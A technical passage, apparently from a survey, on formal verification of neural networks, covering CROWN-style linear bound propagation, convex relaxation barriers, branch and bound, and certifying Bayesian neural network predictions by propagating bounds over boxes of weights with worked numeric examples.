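Substituting for s and t gives −1.5p + 2.75q − 31.5. The weight on p is negative, so the chord gives p ≤ (7/12)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5). The weight on q is positive, and a lower slope of 0 gives q ≥ 0. Therefore

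output ≥ −0.875(2x₁ + x₂ + 5) − 31.5,

which is smallest when 2x₁ + x₂ = 7, where it equals −42. The upper bound, again with lower slopes of 0, is about 24.3. The range [−42, 24.3] is still wider than the truth but much narrower than IBP's [−56, 32].

The improvement comes from collecting terms, because the variable p reaches the output along two paths whose weights after the first relaxation, −3.5 and +2, partly cancel. IBP would assume the worst value of p separately on each path. As *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes, linear bound propagation adds no error through a chain of linear functions, so all the error comes from relaxing the activations.

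CROWN also needs limits l and u for the hidden layers, so it runs the backward substitution for every hidden neuron, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. A poorly chosen slope can make the limits from CROWN looser than those from IBP. In the example, a lower slope of 1 for p gives s a lower limit of −40, whereas IBP gives −36. Both limits are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

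Marzari and colleagues instead estimate the hidden limits by running the network on random inputs from T. These estimates are narrower, and the method certifies radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. But the bounds are statistical, with a confidence of at least 99% in the experiments.

### The absolute value, and how to choose slopes

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods and show why the slope matters. Let

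y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, with T = [−1, 1].

The true range of y is [0, 1]. Both neurons are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1.

IBP bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1, so its range for y is [0, 2]. This range is too wide because one neuron is off whenever the other is on. The chords give the bounds ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives the exact upper bound y ≤ 1.

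For the lower bound, let the two slopes be α₁ and α₂. Then

y ≥ α₁x + α₂(−x) = (α₁ − α₂)x,

and the minimum over T is −|α₁ − α₂|. With slopes of 1 and 0 the bound is −1, which is worse than IBP's. With equal slopes it is 0, which is exact.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 2 |
| Linear bounds, slopes 1 and 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, equal slopes | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle linear program | 0 | 1 |
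| True range | 0 | 1 |

CROWN sets the slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On large networks, its certified radii were 19 to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose lower line is parallel to the chord. On [−1, 1], CROWN gives both neurons a slope of 1, so the bound is exact.

On T = [−0.5, 1], however, the same rule gives a loose bound. The first neuron has inputs in [−0.5, 1] and gets a slope of 1, while the second has inputs in [−1, 0.5] and gets a slope of 0. The lower bound is then x, whose minimum is −0.5. Fast-Lin's slopes of 2/3 and 1/3 give a tighter bound of −1/6, and any two equal slopes give the exact answer, 0. Minimizing the area for each neuron therefore doesn't always give the tightest bound for the network, because the best slope depends on how later layers combine the neurons.

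α-CROWN solves this by treating the slopes as parameters. It computes the bound, takes its gradient with respect to all slopes, adjusts them to raise the bound and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier can stop at any time and still have a sound bound. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes reach the optimum of the triangle program, because they are the free numbers α in Wong and Kolter's dual. The developers of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that includes this method, write in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues that it also optimises the bounds on the hidden layers.

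### The convex barrier

Salman and colleagues tested how good the triangle program is by solving it to its optimum for every hidden neuron as well as for the output, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. The table shows some results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The "robust error" is the share of test images for which some input in T is misclassified. An attack gives a lower limit on this error, and the other columns give proven upper limits.

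| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Triangle program | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The triangle program's bound is always tighter than the quick dual bound, but in the first two rows it is still far above the attack's result. Undiscovered adversarial examples cannot explain all of this gap, because the exact solver proved upper limits 17 and 27 percentage points lower than the triangle program's, even though it had a time limit of an hour and did not finish on every image. In the last row, where training had already favoured this kind of bound, the gap is small.

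Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier and show that it applies to a whole family of methods. CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's bound all relax each activation separately, so none can give a tighter bound than the best relaxation of that kind. Salman and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU and most other common activations, the best bound from the dual of the original, non-convex problem is exactly the same as the bound from that relaxation.

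A small network shows one way the triangle relaxation loses precision. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], with a separate neuron for each term. The output is always 0, but at x = 0 the relaxation allows each neuron to output any value between 0 and ½, and the two values can differ. The triangle program therefore returns [−½, ½].

The maximum of two numbers is a less artificial case. A network can compute it as

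max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs range over [0, 1], their difference x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], and the chord gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The resulting upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the true maximum is 1. The bound is too high there because the neuron's input is 0, so its true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to ½.

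Encoding the maximum differently does not help, because no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) reviews this and similar impossibility results. IBP is weaker still, since even some piecewise linear functions of one input have no network on which it is exact. However, for every continuous piecewise linear function and every positive error, some network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within that error. This helps when the designer is free to choose the network, but a verifier has to work with the network it is given.

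### Constraints that link neurons

The maximum needs only one more constraint. Since x₁ is at most 1, the difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 − x₂, so

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. The triangle cannot express this inequality because it relates the neuron's output only to x₁ − x₂, not to x₁ and x₂ individually. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020) derive the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron whose inputs range over a box in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, and it includes constraints like this one. They report that it verifies significantly more cases than similar algorithms with modest extra computation. The barrier that Salman and colleagues described therefore applies to relaxations that reduce a neuron's inputs to a single number, and a method can overcome it while still treating one neuron at a time.

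Multi-neuron relaxations put the outputs of several neurons into the same inequality. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a joint relaxation of the two neurons forces their outputs to be equal and gives the exact answer, 0. The tightest joint relaxation of k neurons is slow to compute because it may have to cover 2ᵏ on/off combinations, so practical methods use small groups or looser constraints.

Semidefinite relaxation links the neurons through their products. The equation h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

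h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h(h − z) = 0.

The relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable, collects these in a matrix and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. A matrix of true products always satisfies this condition. The relaxation can jointly constrain neurons in different layers, and Salman and colleagues note that their framework does not cover it. The relaxation's main drawback is the size of the matrix, which has at least 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 neurons.

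Mao and colleagues asked whether linking enough neurons could make a convex relaxation exact for all networks. They proved that it cannot. Their proof, which they have formalised in Lean so that a computer can check it, uses a simple construction. Take x in [−1, 1] and let the first layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1),  h₂ = ReLU(x).

As x increases, the point (h₁, h₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). This path has a corner, so it is not convex. Any convex set containing it must also contain the midpoint of its ends, (1, ½), which no input produces. Now let the rest of the network compute

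2|h₁ − 1| + 2|h₂ − ½|.

The output is at least 1 everywhere on the path, but it is 0 at (1, ½), so the lower bound cannot exceed 0, even if the relaxation treats all neurons in a layer jointly and as tightly as possible. Scaling up the output can make the error arbitrarily large.

A constraint that spans both layers would fix this example, but it no longer reaches both parts of the network if enough layers that copy their input are inserted between them. Mao and colleagues use such layers to extend the result to relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the layers below 1. They call the extended result a universal convex barrier. A relaxation that treats the whole network at once can be exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. Semidefinite relaxation spans all layers, so this argument does not directly rule out that it is exact. However, it cannot always be exact unless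 P = NP, because solvers can approximate semidefinite programs closely in polynomial time.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes a verifier complete by restoring the search over on/off states only where the relaxation is too loose. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual loop. The verifier computes a relaxed bound, and if the bound is positive, the property holds. If it isn't, and the verifier has not found a real adversarial example, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into one part with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each part, so the verifier no longer has to relax it with a triangle, and the bounds on other neurons may tighten. The property holds for T once the verifier has proved it for every part. A linear program exactly solves any part with no unstable neurons left, so the procedure always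 ends.

With linear bound propagation, splitting a neuron may not improve the bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the method bounds each neuron independently and has no built-in way to use the condition z ≥ 0. For the absolute value, the first neuron is always on in the part with x ≥ 0, so ReLU(x) = x. If the second neuron keeps its lower line with slope 0, the bound is y ≥ x. The final step minimises this over all of T, including the negative inputs that the split has excluded, and returns −1.

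β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Inside this part βx cannot be negative, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

y ≥ x − βx.

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 for every x in T, and the bound is exact. In the other part, the first neuron outputs 0, and the second neuron's lower line gives y ≥ 0. For a full network, β-CROWN uses one multiplier per split neuron and optimises all of them together with the slopes. Any nonnegative β is valid, so here too the verifier can stop optimising early without losing soundness. Bound propagation also runs well on graphics processors, which can process many parts of the problem at once.

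Complete verification can be very slow in the worst case, since every split can double the number of parts. Mao and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another, with d − 1 unstable neurons. To find its exact range, branch and bound with DeepPoly has to go through all 2ᵈ⁻¹ combinations, which is more than a million for 21 inputs. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splits on this network. More generally, Mao and colleagues prove that its worst-case number of parts is never higher than that of a single-neuron relaxation. It may still be slower, because each part takes much longer to bound.

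Current verifiers combine these ideas. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adds cutting planes to its search. These are inequalities that every actual state of the network satisfies but that exclude part of the relaxed set, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ does for the maximum. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) also aims to tighten the bounds after each split, so that the search tree grows more slowly.

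The choice of neuron to split also matters, because some splits remove most of the relaxation error while others hardly change the bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses counterexamples to guide this choice. The verifier can also save work by recording conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that a linear program has shown to be impossible, and skipping every later part that contains one. Ehlers used conflicts in 2017, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) develops ways to reuse them.

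Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero works well because the function is linear on each side. A sigmoid stays curved however often the verifier splits its range. Each split narrows the gap between the curve and its enclosing lines without closing it, so the bound can approach the true minimum but may never reach it. To prove something about a BNN's decision, the verifier has to handle such curves even if all the hidden neurons are ReLUs, because it must propagate bounds through the softmax.

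## Relaxation over inputs and weights together

To cover infinitely many networks from a Gaussian posterior in one calculation, a method can let every weight range over its own interval. These intervals form a weight box R, and the task is to find limits y_L and y_U such that

y_L ≤ fʷ(x) ≤ y_U for every x in T and every w in R.

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues extended interval bound propagation (IBP) and linear bound propagation (LBP) to cover inputs and weights together. They were looking for boxes of weights that contain only robust networks, but the output bounds for each box, weighted by its posterior probability, can also be used to bound the averaged prediction.

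### Products of two unknowns

Before its activation function, neuron i of a layer computes

ζᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ zⱼ + bᵢ.

With fixed weights this is a linear function of the inputs zⱼ, so only the activation needs relaxing. When the weights vary too, every term is a product wz of two unknowns. This product is neither convex nor concave, because it equals z² along the line w = z and −z² along w = −z. A verifier therefore has to relax the previously linear layers as well.

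The degree of the products also grows with depth. If the on/off state of every ReLU is known, a network with fixed weights is linear in x. With variable weights, it is a polynomial in x and the weights, whose degree rises by one with each layer. The small network from the first section, f(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x), becomes the degree-three polynomial w1·w2·x when its ReLU is on.

### The four-corner rule

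IBP needs only one change. Suppose w lies in [w_L, w_U] and z lies in [z_L, z_U]. For any fixed w, the product wz is linear in z, so it is smallest at z_L or z_U. At either of these ends it is linear in w, so it is smallest at w_L or w_U. The minimum is therefore the smallest of the four corner products

w_L z_L,  w_L z_U,  w_U z_L,  w_U z_U,

and the maximum is the largest of them. For w in [−1, 2] and z in [3, 5], the corners are −3, −5, 6 and 10, so the product lies in [−5, 10].

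Summing the minima over all inputs j and adding the lower limit of the bias gives a lower limit for ζᵢ. The maxima and the upper limit of the bias give the upper limit in the same way. If the activation function never decreases, it then acts on the two limits as before. For other functions, Wicker and colleagues split the range into pieces on which the function only rises or only falls.

For the small network, let each weight lie within two standard deviations of its mean. Then w1 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and w2 in [1.6, 2.4], while x lies in [0.9, 1.1] as before.

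| Quantity | Weights at their means | Weights in the box |
|---|---|---|
| w1·x | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.72, 1.32] |
| Logit | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.152, 3.168] |
| Probability of class 1 | [0.858, 0.900] | [0.760, 0.960] |

The logit's interval is five times as wide as at the mean weights, but interval arithmetic adds no relaxation error here because each of w1, w2 and x appears only once in the formula. For example, the network with w1 = 0.8 and w2 = 1.6 is in the box, and its logit at x = 0.9 is exactly 1.152.

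For the same reason, the limits for a single neuron are exact whenever its weights and inputs can vary independently. As with fixed weights, IBP loses precision when several neurons in the next layer share an input. Convolutional layers add a second source of error. They apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image, and Wicker and colleagues rewrite these layers as fully connected ones. With interval weights, copies of the same weight can then take different values. This is impossible in any network in the posterior, so the bounds are looser, though still sound.

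The four-corner rule has a practical drawback. It compares four products for every weight before adding anything up, so it cannot use the fast routines for ordinary matrix multiplication. An algorithm by the mathematician Siegfried Rump avoids this by describing each interval by its midpoint and radius. If w = m_w + a and z = m_z + b, where a and b are at most r_w and r_z in size, then

wz − m_w m_z = m_w b + a m_z + ab,

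so the product lies within |m_w| r_z + r_w |m_z| + r_w r_z of m_w m_z. For whole layers, these terms are ordinary matrix products. Setting r_w to zero gives back the rule for fixed weights. According to Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, interval matrix operations of this kind take at most four times as long as ordinary ones.

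The faster rule can give an interval wider than the exact one. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Wicker and colleagues cite an over-approximation factor of 1.5. For example, the product of two numbers in [0, 2] has the exact range [0, 4], but the rule gives a midpoint of 1 and a radius of 3. The resulting interval is [−2, 4], which is 1.5 times as wide. For the small network, the rule gives a logit in [0.832, 3.168]. The upper limit is exact, but the lower one is 0.32 too low.

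### McCormick's inequalities

LBP needs linear functions that lie below and above each product. They follow from the fact that the product of two nonnegative numbers is never negative. Since w − w_L and z − z_L are both nonnegative on the box,

(w − w_L)(z − z_L) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and leaving wz on one side gives a linear lower bound. The other three combinations of ends work in the same way, and together they are McCormick's inequalities:

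wz ≥ w_L z + z_L w − w_L z_L
wz ≥ w_U z + z_U w − w_U z_U
wz ≤ w_U z + z_L w − w_U z_L
wz ≤ w_L z + z_U w − w_L z_U

The limits are constants, so the right-hand sides are linear in w and z. The four inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the product, a tetrahedron whose corners are the four corner points of the graph. The triangle is the corresponding set for a ReLU.

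The gap between the product and the higher of the two lower bounds is largest at the centre of the box, where it is a quarter of the box's area, (w_U − w_L)(z_U − z_L)/4. The same holds for the upper bounds. In the first layer of the small network, the intervals have widths 0.4 and 0.2, so the gap is at most 0.02. If either interval shrinks to a point, the gap is zero and the layer is linear again.

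### Linear bounds in x and w

Wicker and colleagues use the first and third of these inequalities. In the first layer they replace every product W_ij x_j by its linear lower bound and every bias by its lower limit. This gives a lower bound on ζᵢ that is linear in the input x and in the weights. The minimum of this bound over T and R and the maximum of the corresponding upper bound are the limits needed to draw straight lines below and above the activation function.

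In the next layer the first inequality reads

W_ij z_j ≥ w_L z_j + z_L W_ij − w_L z_L,

where w_L and z_L are now the lower limits of W_ij and z_j. The method already has linear functions below and above z_j. It substitutes the lower one if w_L is positive and the upper one if w_L is negative. Adding up the terms gives a linear function of x, the weights of the earlier layers and the weights of the current one. The same step takes the bounds through every later layer.

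For the small network, the first layer gives w1·x ≥ 0.8x + 0.9w1 − 0.72, and the second turns this into

logit ≥ 1.28x + 1.44w1 + 0.72w2 − 2.304.

At x = 0.9, w1 = 0.8 and w2 = 1.6, the right-hand side is 1.152, the same as IBP's bound. LBP could not improve on that because IBP was already exact.

It does better when one quantity reaches the output along two paths. Let the hidden neuron h, which lies in [0.72, 1.32], feed two logits, A = v1·h and B = v2·h, with v1 in [1.9, 2.1] and v2 in [0.9, 1.1]. IBP puts A in [1.368, 2.772] and B in [0.648, 1.452]. The intervals overlap, so this does not prove that class A wins. McCormick's inequalities give

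A ≥ 1.9h + 0.72v1 − 1.368 and B ≤ 1.1h + 0.72v2 − 0.792,

and therefore

A − B ≥ 0.8h + 0.72v1 − 0.72v2 − 0.576.

The minimum of the right-hand side is 0.576, which is also the exact minimum of A − B, so A exceeds B for every input and every network in the box. This bound improves on IBP's because the two terms in h largely cancel. Subtracting v2 from v1 before applying IBP would give the same result here, but that works only in the last layer.

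Using only two of the four inequalities can make LBP worse than IBP. If w and z both range over [−1, 1], the first inequality is wz ≥ −w − z − 1. The minimum of its right-hand side is −3, while IBP's four-corner rule gives −1. The second lower bound also has a minimum of −3, but the average of the two is the constant −1, which is the true minimum of wz. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is valid, so a verifier could tune the mixture as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. The problem does not occur when z_L ≥ 0, which can be the case for pixel values and ReLU outputs.

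LBP also takes longer than IBP. For K hidden layers whose largest weight matrix has size n × m, Wicker and colleagues give a running time proportional to K·n·m for IBP and K²·n·m for LBP. LBP has the extra factor of K because its bounds on each neuron include coefficients for the weights of all earlier layers.

Wicker and colleagues compared IBP and LBP on a BNN with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. One property requires the BNN to advise a climb throughout certain regions. IBP proved that at least 97.0% of the posterior satisfies this property, and LBP proved at least 98.7%, but LBP took 628 seconds and IBP took 117. For two easier properties, both methods proved a lower bound of 99.99%. Both used the same number of weight boxes in each comparison, so it remains open whether IBP could have matched LBP's bound by using the extra time to process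 more boxes.

### Backward substitution with interval weights

Wicker and colleagues carry their linear bounds forwards, from the input to the output. CROWN works backwards. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues extended it to interval weights to certify a training procedure against data poisoning, in which an adversary changes some of the training examples to influence the trained network.

Their method follows training step by step and keeps an interval around each weight that contains every value the adversary could have caused. Each step requires bounding the gradients as the weights, and possibly the data, vary within intervals. After the last step, it bounds the network's output over the box formed by the final weight intervals. If the adversary can also alter the input after training, as in a backdoor attack, inputs and weights vary together as they do for a BNN. But a poisoning certificate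 has to cover every weight vector the adversary could have reached, however unlikely, while a method for BNNs can choose boxes that leave out improbable weights.

Ordinary CROWN replaces a neuron by its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. With interval weights, the coefficients are intervals too, and an interval that contains zero has no definite sign, so Sosnin and colleagues then use a constant bound for the neuron instead of a line. They note that others had already used linear bounds with interval weights to account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

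The result is not always tighter than IBP, because the order of multiplication matters for intervals. Suppose a network without activation functions computes x₁ − x₂ in its first layer, with fixed weights and both inputs in [1, 1.1], and its second layer multiplies the result by a weight in [0.5, 1.5]. IBP works forwards and finds that the difference lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and the output in [−0.15, 0.15], which is exact. Working backwards gives x₁ a coefficient in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ one in [−1.5, −0.5]. The calculation then treats the two coefficients as independent, although both come from the same weight, and the output's interval grows to [−1.15, 1.15].

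In experiments on predicting household electricity use, CROWN gave narrower weight intervals for deeper networks, while IBP could be better for shallow, wide ones. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both and keep the tighter bound for each quantity. Their version of CROWN, like the original, takes time proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, compared with mn² for IBP. They use IBP alone for the gradients, partly because linear bounds on the softmax can be orders of magnitude looser than the constant bounds 0 and 1.

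### Why exact encodings become harder

For a ReLU network with fixed weights, an exact encoding uses one binary variable per neuron for its on/off state. The remaining constraints are linear, so a mixed-integer linear programming solver can, in principle, find the true minimum. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the same encoding with the weights as variables. The constraints then contain products of weights and neuron outputs, which makes them quadratic and non-convex.

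When the weights vary as well as the inputs, branch and bound can no longer finish with a linear program once every neuron's state is known, because it still has to minimize a polynomial over the inputs and weights. A solver can continue by splitting the intervals of individual weights, since McCormick's inequalities are more accurate on smaller boxes, but even a modest network has tens of thousands of weights to split.

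To avoid the quadratic constraints, Sosnin and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and impose McCormick's four inequalities on it. If they also let the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, they obtain a linear program. It can preserve relationships between weights that separate intervals discard. But a layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons already contains 78,400 products, each of which needs four inequalities. The inequalities also depend on good limits for the neurons, which Sosnin and colleagues still compute with interval arithmetic.

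### Extreme networks inside the box

Even an exact solver would often return very wide limits, because a weight box contains networks that the posterior would practically never produce. Take a neuron with 784 inputs, all equal to 0.5, and independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Before the ReLU its value has a standard deviation of

0.05 · 0.5 · √784 = 0.7.

Now let each weight range over five standard deviations on either side of its mean, from −0.25 to 0.25. The four-corner rule gives limits of

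±0.25 · 0.5 · 784 = ±98.

This is 140 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of drawing a value that extreme is below 10⁻⁴²⁰⁰. The limits are still exact for this box, which contains the network whose 784 weights all equal 0.25.

In a random draw, some weights are above their means and others below, so their effects mostly cancel. The sum's typical deviation from its mean therefore grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. At the corner of the box, all the weights deviate in the same direction, so the sum's deviation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If each weight's interval extends k standard deviations from its mean, the limits on the sum for n equal inputs are k√n of the sum's standard deviations from its mean. The small network doesn't show this effect because each of its neurons has a single input.

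Narrower intervals reduce the limits in proportion, but the box then contains less of the posterior. A constraint on the sum would be much more efficient, because fewer than one in a million networks give this neuron a value outside ±3.5, five standard deviations of the sum. But the set of weights that satisfies this constraint is not a box, because the constraint applies to all 784 weights jointly.

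The limits get looser in later layers. Suppose 100 such neurons feed another neuron whose weights have the same distribution. After the ReLU, each of the 100 can reach 98, so the next neuron's limits are ±0.25 · 98 · 100 = ±2,450. Its actual standard deviation is about 0.25, so the limits are almost 10,000 standard deviations away. Sosnin and colleagues also note that interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

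The posterior's variance also matters, because a box that spans a given number of standard deviations widens as they grow. Wicker and colleagues compared three kinds of variational inference on MNIST and consistently proved the lowest values of P_safe for BayesByBackprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues. They suspect that its posterior has a higher variance, which would widen the weight intervals and loosen the bounds, but they did not test this explanation separately.

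## Bounding the posterior average with boxes of weights

Output bounds for one box of weights hold only for the networks inside it. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues combined the bounds from several boxes into bounds on the posterior predictive. They multiplied each box's bounds by its posterior mass, the probability the posterior gives it. For all weights outside the boxes, they assumed the worst value the output could have.

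### The bound and its proof

Let R₁, …, R_M be weight boxes that do not overlap, and let mᵢ be the posterior mass of Rᵢ. For the required class c, suppose bound propagation has produced limits aᵢ and bᵢ such that

aᵢ ≤ p(c|x,w) ≤ bᵢ for every x in T and every w in Rᵢ.

The boxes leave out a mass of r = 1 − Σᵢ mᵢ. Then for every x in T,

Σᵢ mᵢ aᵢ ≤ E[ p(c|x,w) ] ≤ Σᵢ mᵢ bᵢ + r.

To prove this, split the average into one integral per box and one over the remaining weights:

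E[ p(c|x,w) ] = Σᵢ ∫_Rᵢ p(c|x,w) p(w|D) dw + ∫_rest p(c|x,w) p(w|D) dw.

Inside Rᵢ the class probability is at least aᵢ, so the integral over Rᵢ is at least mᵢaᵢ. The last integral is at least 0 because probabilities are nonnegative. Adding these up gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows similarly because the class probability is at most bᵢ inside Rᵢ and at most 1 elsewhere. Since mᵢ, aᵢ and bᵢ don't depend on x, both bounds hold for every x in T.

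With a single set of weights, the lower bound is the earlier ηp, where a share η of the networks gives class c a probability of at least p throughout T. Using several boxes improves this bound because each box has its own minimum probability for c, so even a box whose networks give c a probability of only 0.3 adds to it.

Wicker and colleagues choose the boxes by drawing weight vectors from the posterior and placing a box around each. The inequality holds for any boxes that do not overlap, so an unlucky draw can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. In the statistical methods described earlier, the estimate itself comes from the sample, so an unlucky sample gives a false answer. A user could also skip the sampling and centre one box on the posterior mean. For independent Gaussian weights, no other box with the same side lengths has more posterior mass.

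The distance between the two bounds is

Σᵢ mᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) + r.

Wider boxes leave out less of the posterior, which reduces r, but their output limits are further apart. The lower bound for class c is at most 1 − r, and the upper bound for each rival is at least r. So if the boxes cover half of the posterior or less, the bounds cannot prove the decision, however robust the individual networks are.

### From logits to class probabilities

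Bound propagation gives limits on the logits, and the method has to turn them into limits on the softmax probability. The probability of class c rises with its own logit and falls with every other logit. It is therefore lowest when the logit of c is at its lower limit L_c and every other logit j is at its upper limit U_j:

a = exp(L_c) / ( exp(L_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(U_j) ).

Exchanging the lower and upper limits gives b. Both formulas are exact if the logits can vary independently, but in a real network they usually cannot, because they depend on the same hidden neurons.

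Bounds on the differences between logits keep some of this dependence. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_c) gives

p(c|x,w) = 1 / ( 1 + Σ_{j≠c} exp(f_j − f_c) ),

so an upper limit on each difference f_j − f_c is enough. In the earlier example with one hidden neuron and two logits, IBP put A in [1.368, 2.772] and B in [0.648, 1.452], while LBP proved that A − B is at least 0.576. The separate limits give class A a probability of at least 0.479, and the difference gives at least 0.640. With the first figure, this box could never prove the decision for A by itself. With the second it can, as long as it covers more than 78% of the posterior.

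### The mass of a box

For independent Gaussian weights, the mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight. If weight j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and its interval is [lⱼ, uⱼ], then

P(R) = Πⱼ ½ [ erf( (uⱼ − μⱼ) / (√2 σⱼ) ) − erf( (lⱼ − μⱼ) / (√2 σⱼ) ) ].

The error function erf is a standard function related to the area under the Gaussian curve. Each factor is the probability that one weight falls in its interval. When every interval extends k standard deviations on either side of the mean, all the factors are equal and the mass of a box with n weights is

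erf(k/√2)ⁿ.

The share of the posterior's mass within ±kσ does not depend on the size of the standard deviations, so it is the same for a very narrow posterior and a very wide one.

The product formula fails when the weights are correlated, and for that case Wicker and colleagues refer to standard numerical methods for integrating a Gaussian over a box. Such a method would also need a guaranteed limit on its error for the final bound to stay sound.

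### A certificate for the small network

In the small network f(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x), a box that extends two standard deviations on either side of both means has a mass of 0.9545² = 0.911. IBP showed that the networks in this box give class 1 a probability between 0.760 and 0.960 for every x in [0.9, 1.1]. The bounds on the averaged probability are therefore

0.911 · 0.760 = 0.692 and 0.911 · 0.960 + 0.089 = 0.963.

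The lower bound is above one half, which certifies that the BNN chooses class 1 on the whole input region. The true averaged probability lies between 0.855 and 0.897.

Other box sizes give the following results:

| Half-width of the box | Mass | Lowest probability in the box | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.466 | 0.811 | 0.378 | 0.970 |
| 2σ | 0.911 | 0.760 | 0.692 | 0.963 |
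| 2.5σ | 0.975 | 0.734 | 0.715 | 0.970 |
| 3σ | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.976 |
| 5σ | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.993 |

The smallest box contains less than half of the posterior mass, so it proves nothing, even though all its networks clearly predict class 1. Widening the box beyond about 2.5σ weakens the bound, because the added mass no longer makes up for the worse networks that the box then includes.

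Dividing a large box into smaller ones tightens the bound. Suppose we cut the ±3σ interval of each weight into three equal parts, which gives nine boxes. Their total mass is still 0.995, but the worst network in the large box now determines the bound only for the small box that contains it. The lower bound on the average rises from 0.703 to 0.804.

That difference could matter if some mistakes are worse than others. If wrongly choosing class 1 is four times as bad as wrongly choosing class 0, class 1 is the best decision only when its probability is above 0.8. Wicker and colleagues note that their bounds also apply when mistakes are not equally bad, with the appropriate threshold in place of one half. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision can be proved using the nine boxes but not using the single box.

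Using smaller boxes tightens the lower bound only up to a point. Each box has its own worst input, so even with perfect propagation and infinitely many tiny boxes, the bound would only approach the average of the networks' separate minima. In the small network, this limit is practically equal to the minimum of the average, but it can be much lower, as with the three networks that fail on different parts of T. Wicker and colleagues say that more samples need not make the bounds converge, because of errors in bound propagation.

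### Overlapping boxes

Boxes around randomly drawn weight vectors may overlap, and adding their masses would then count some networks twice. Suppose two boxes have masses of 0.6 and 0.5, an overlap of 0.3, and lower limits of 0.8 and 0.7. The uncorrected sum is

0.6 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.83.

But the two boxes together cover only 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8 of the posterior, so a bound of 0.83 cannot follow from them. In the overlap both limits are valid, and the higher one is the better choice. The correction therefore subtracts the lower one:

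0.83 − 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.62.

Cutting the overlap out of one box is an alternative, but what remains is usually not a box. Covering it with boxes can take up to two pieces for every weight. The intersection of two boxes, however, is always a box, so the product formula gives its mass directly. This is why Wicker and colleagues use Bonferroni's inequalities, which bound the mass of a union by the masses of intersections:

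Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) − Σ_{i<j} P(Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ) ≤ P(R₁ ∪ … ∪ R_M) ≤ Σᵢ P(Rᵢ).

Adding the intersections of three boxes gives a new upper bound, subtracting those of four gives a new lower bound, and so on. Including all the terms gives the exact result.

For the lower bound on the average, the pairwise version becomes

Σᵢ mᵢ aᵢ − Σ_{i<j} min(aᵢ, aⱼ) P(Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ).

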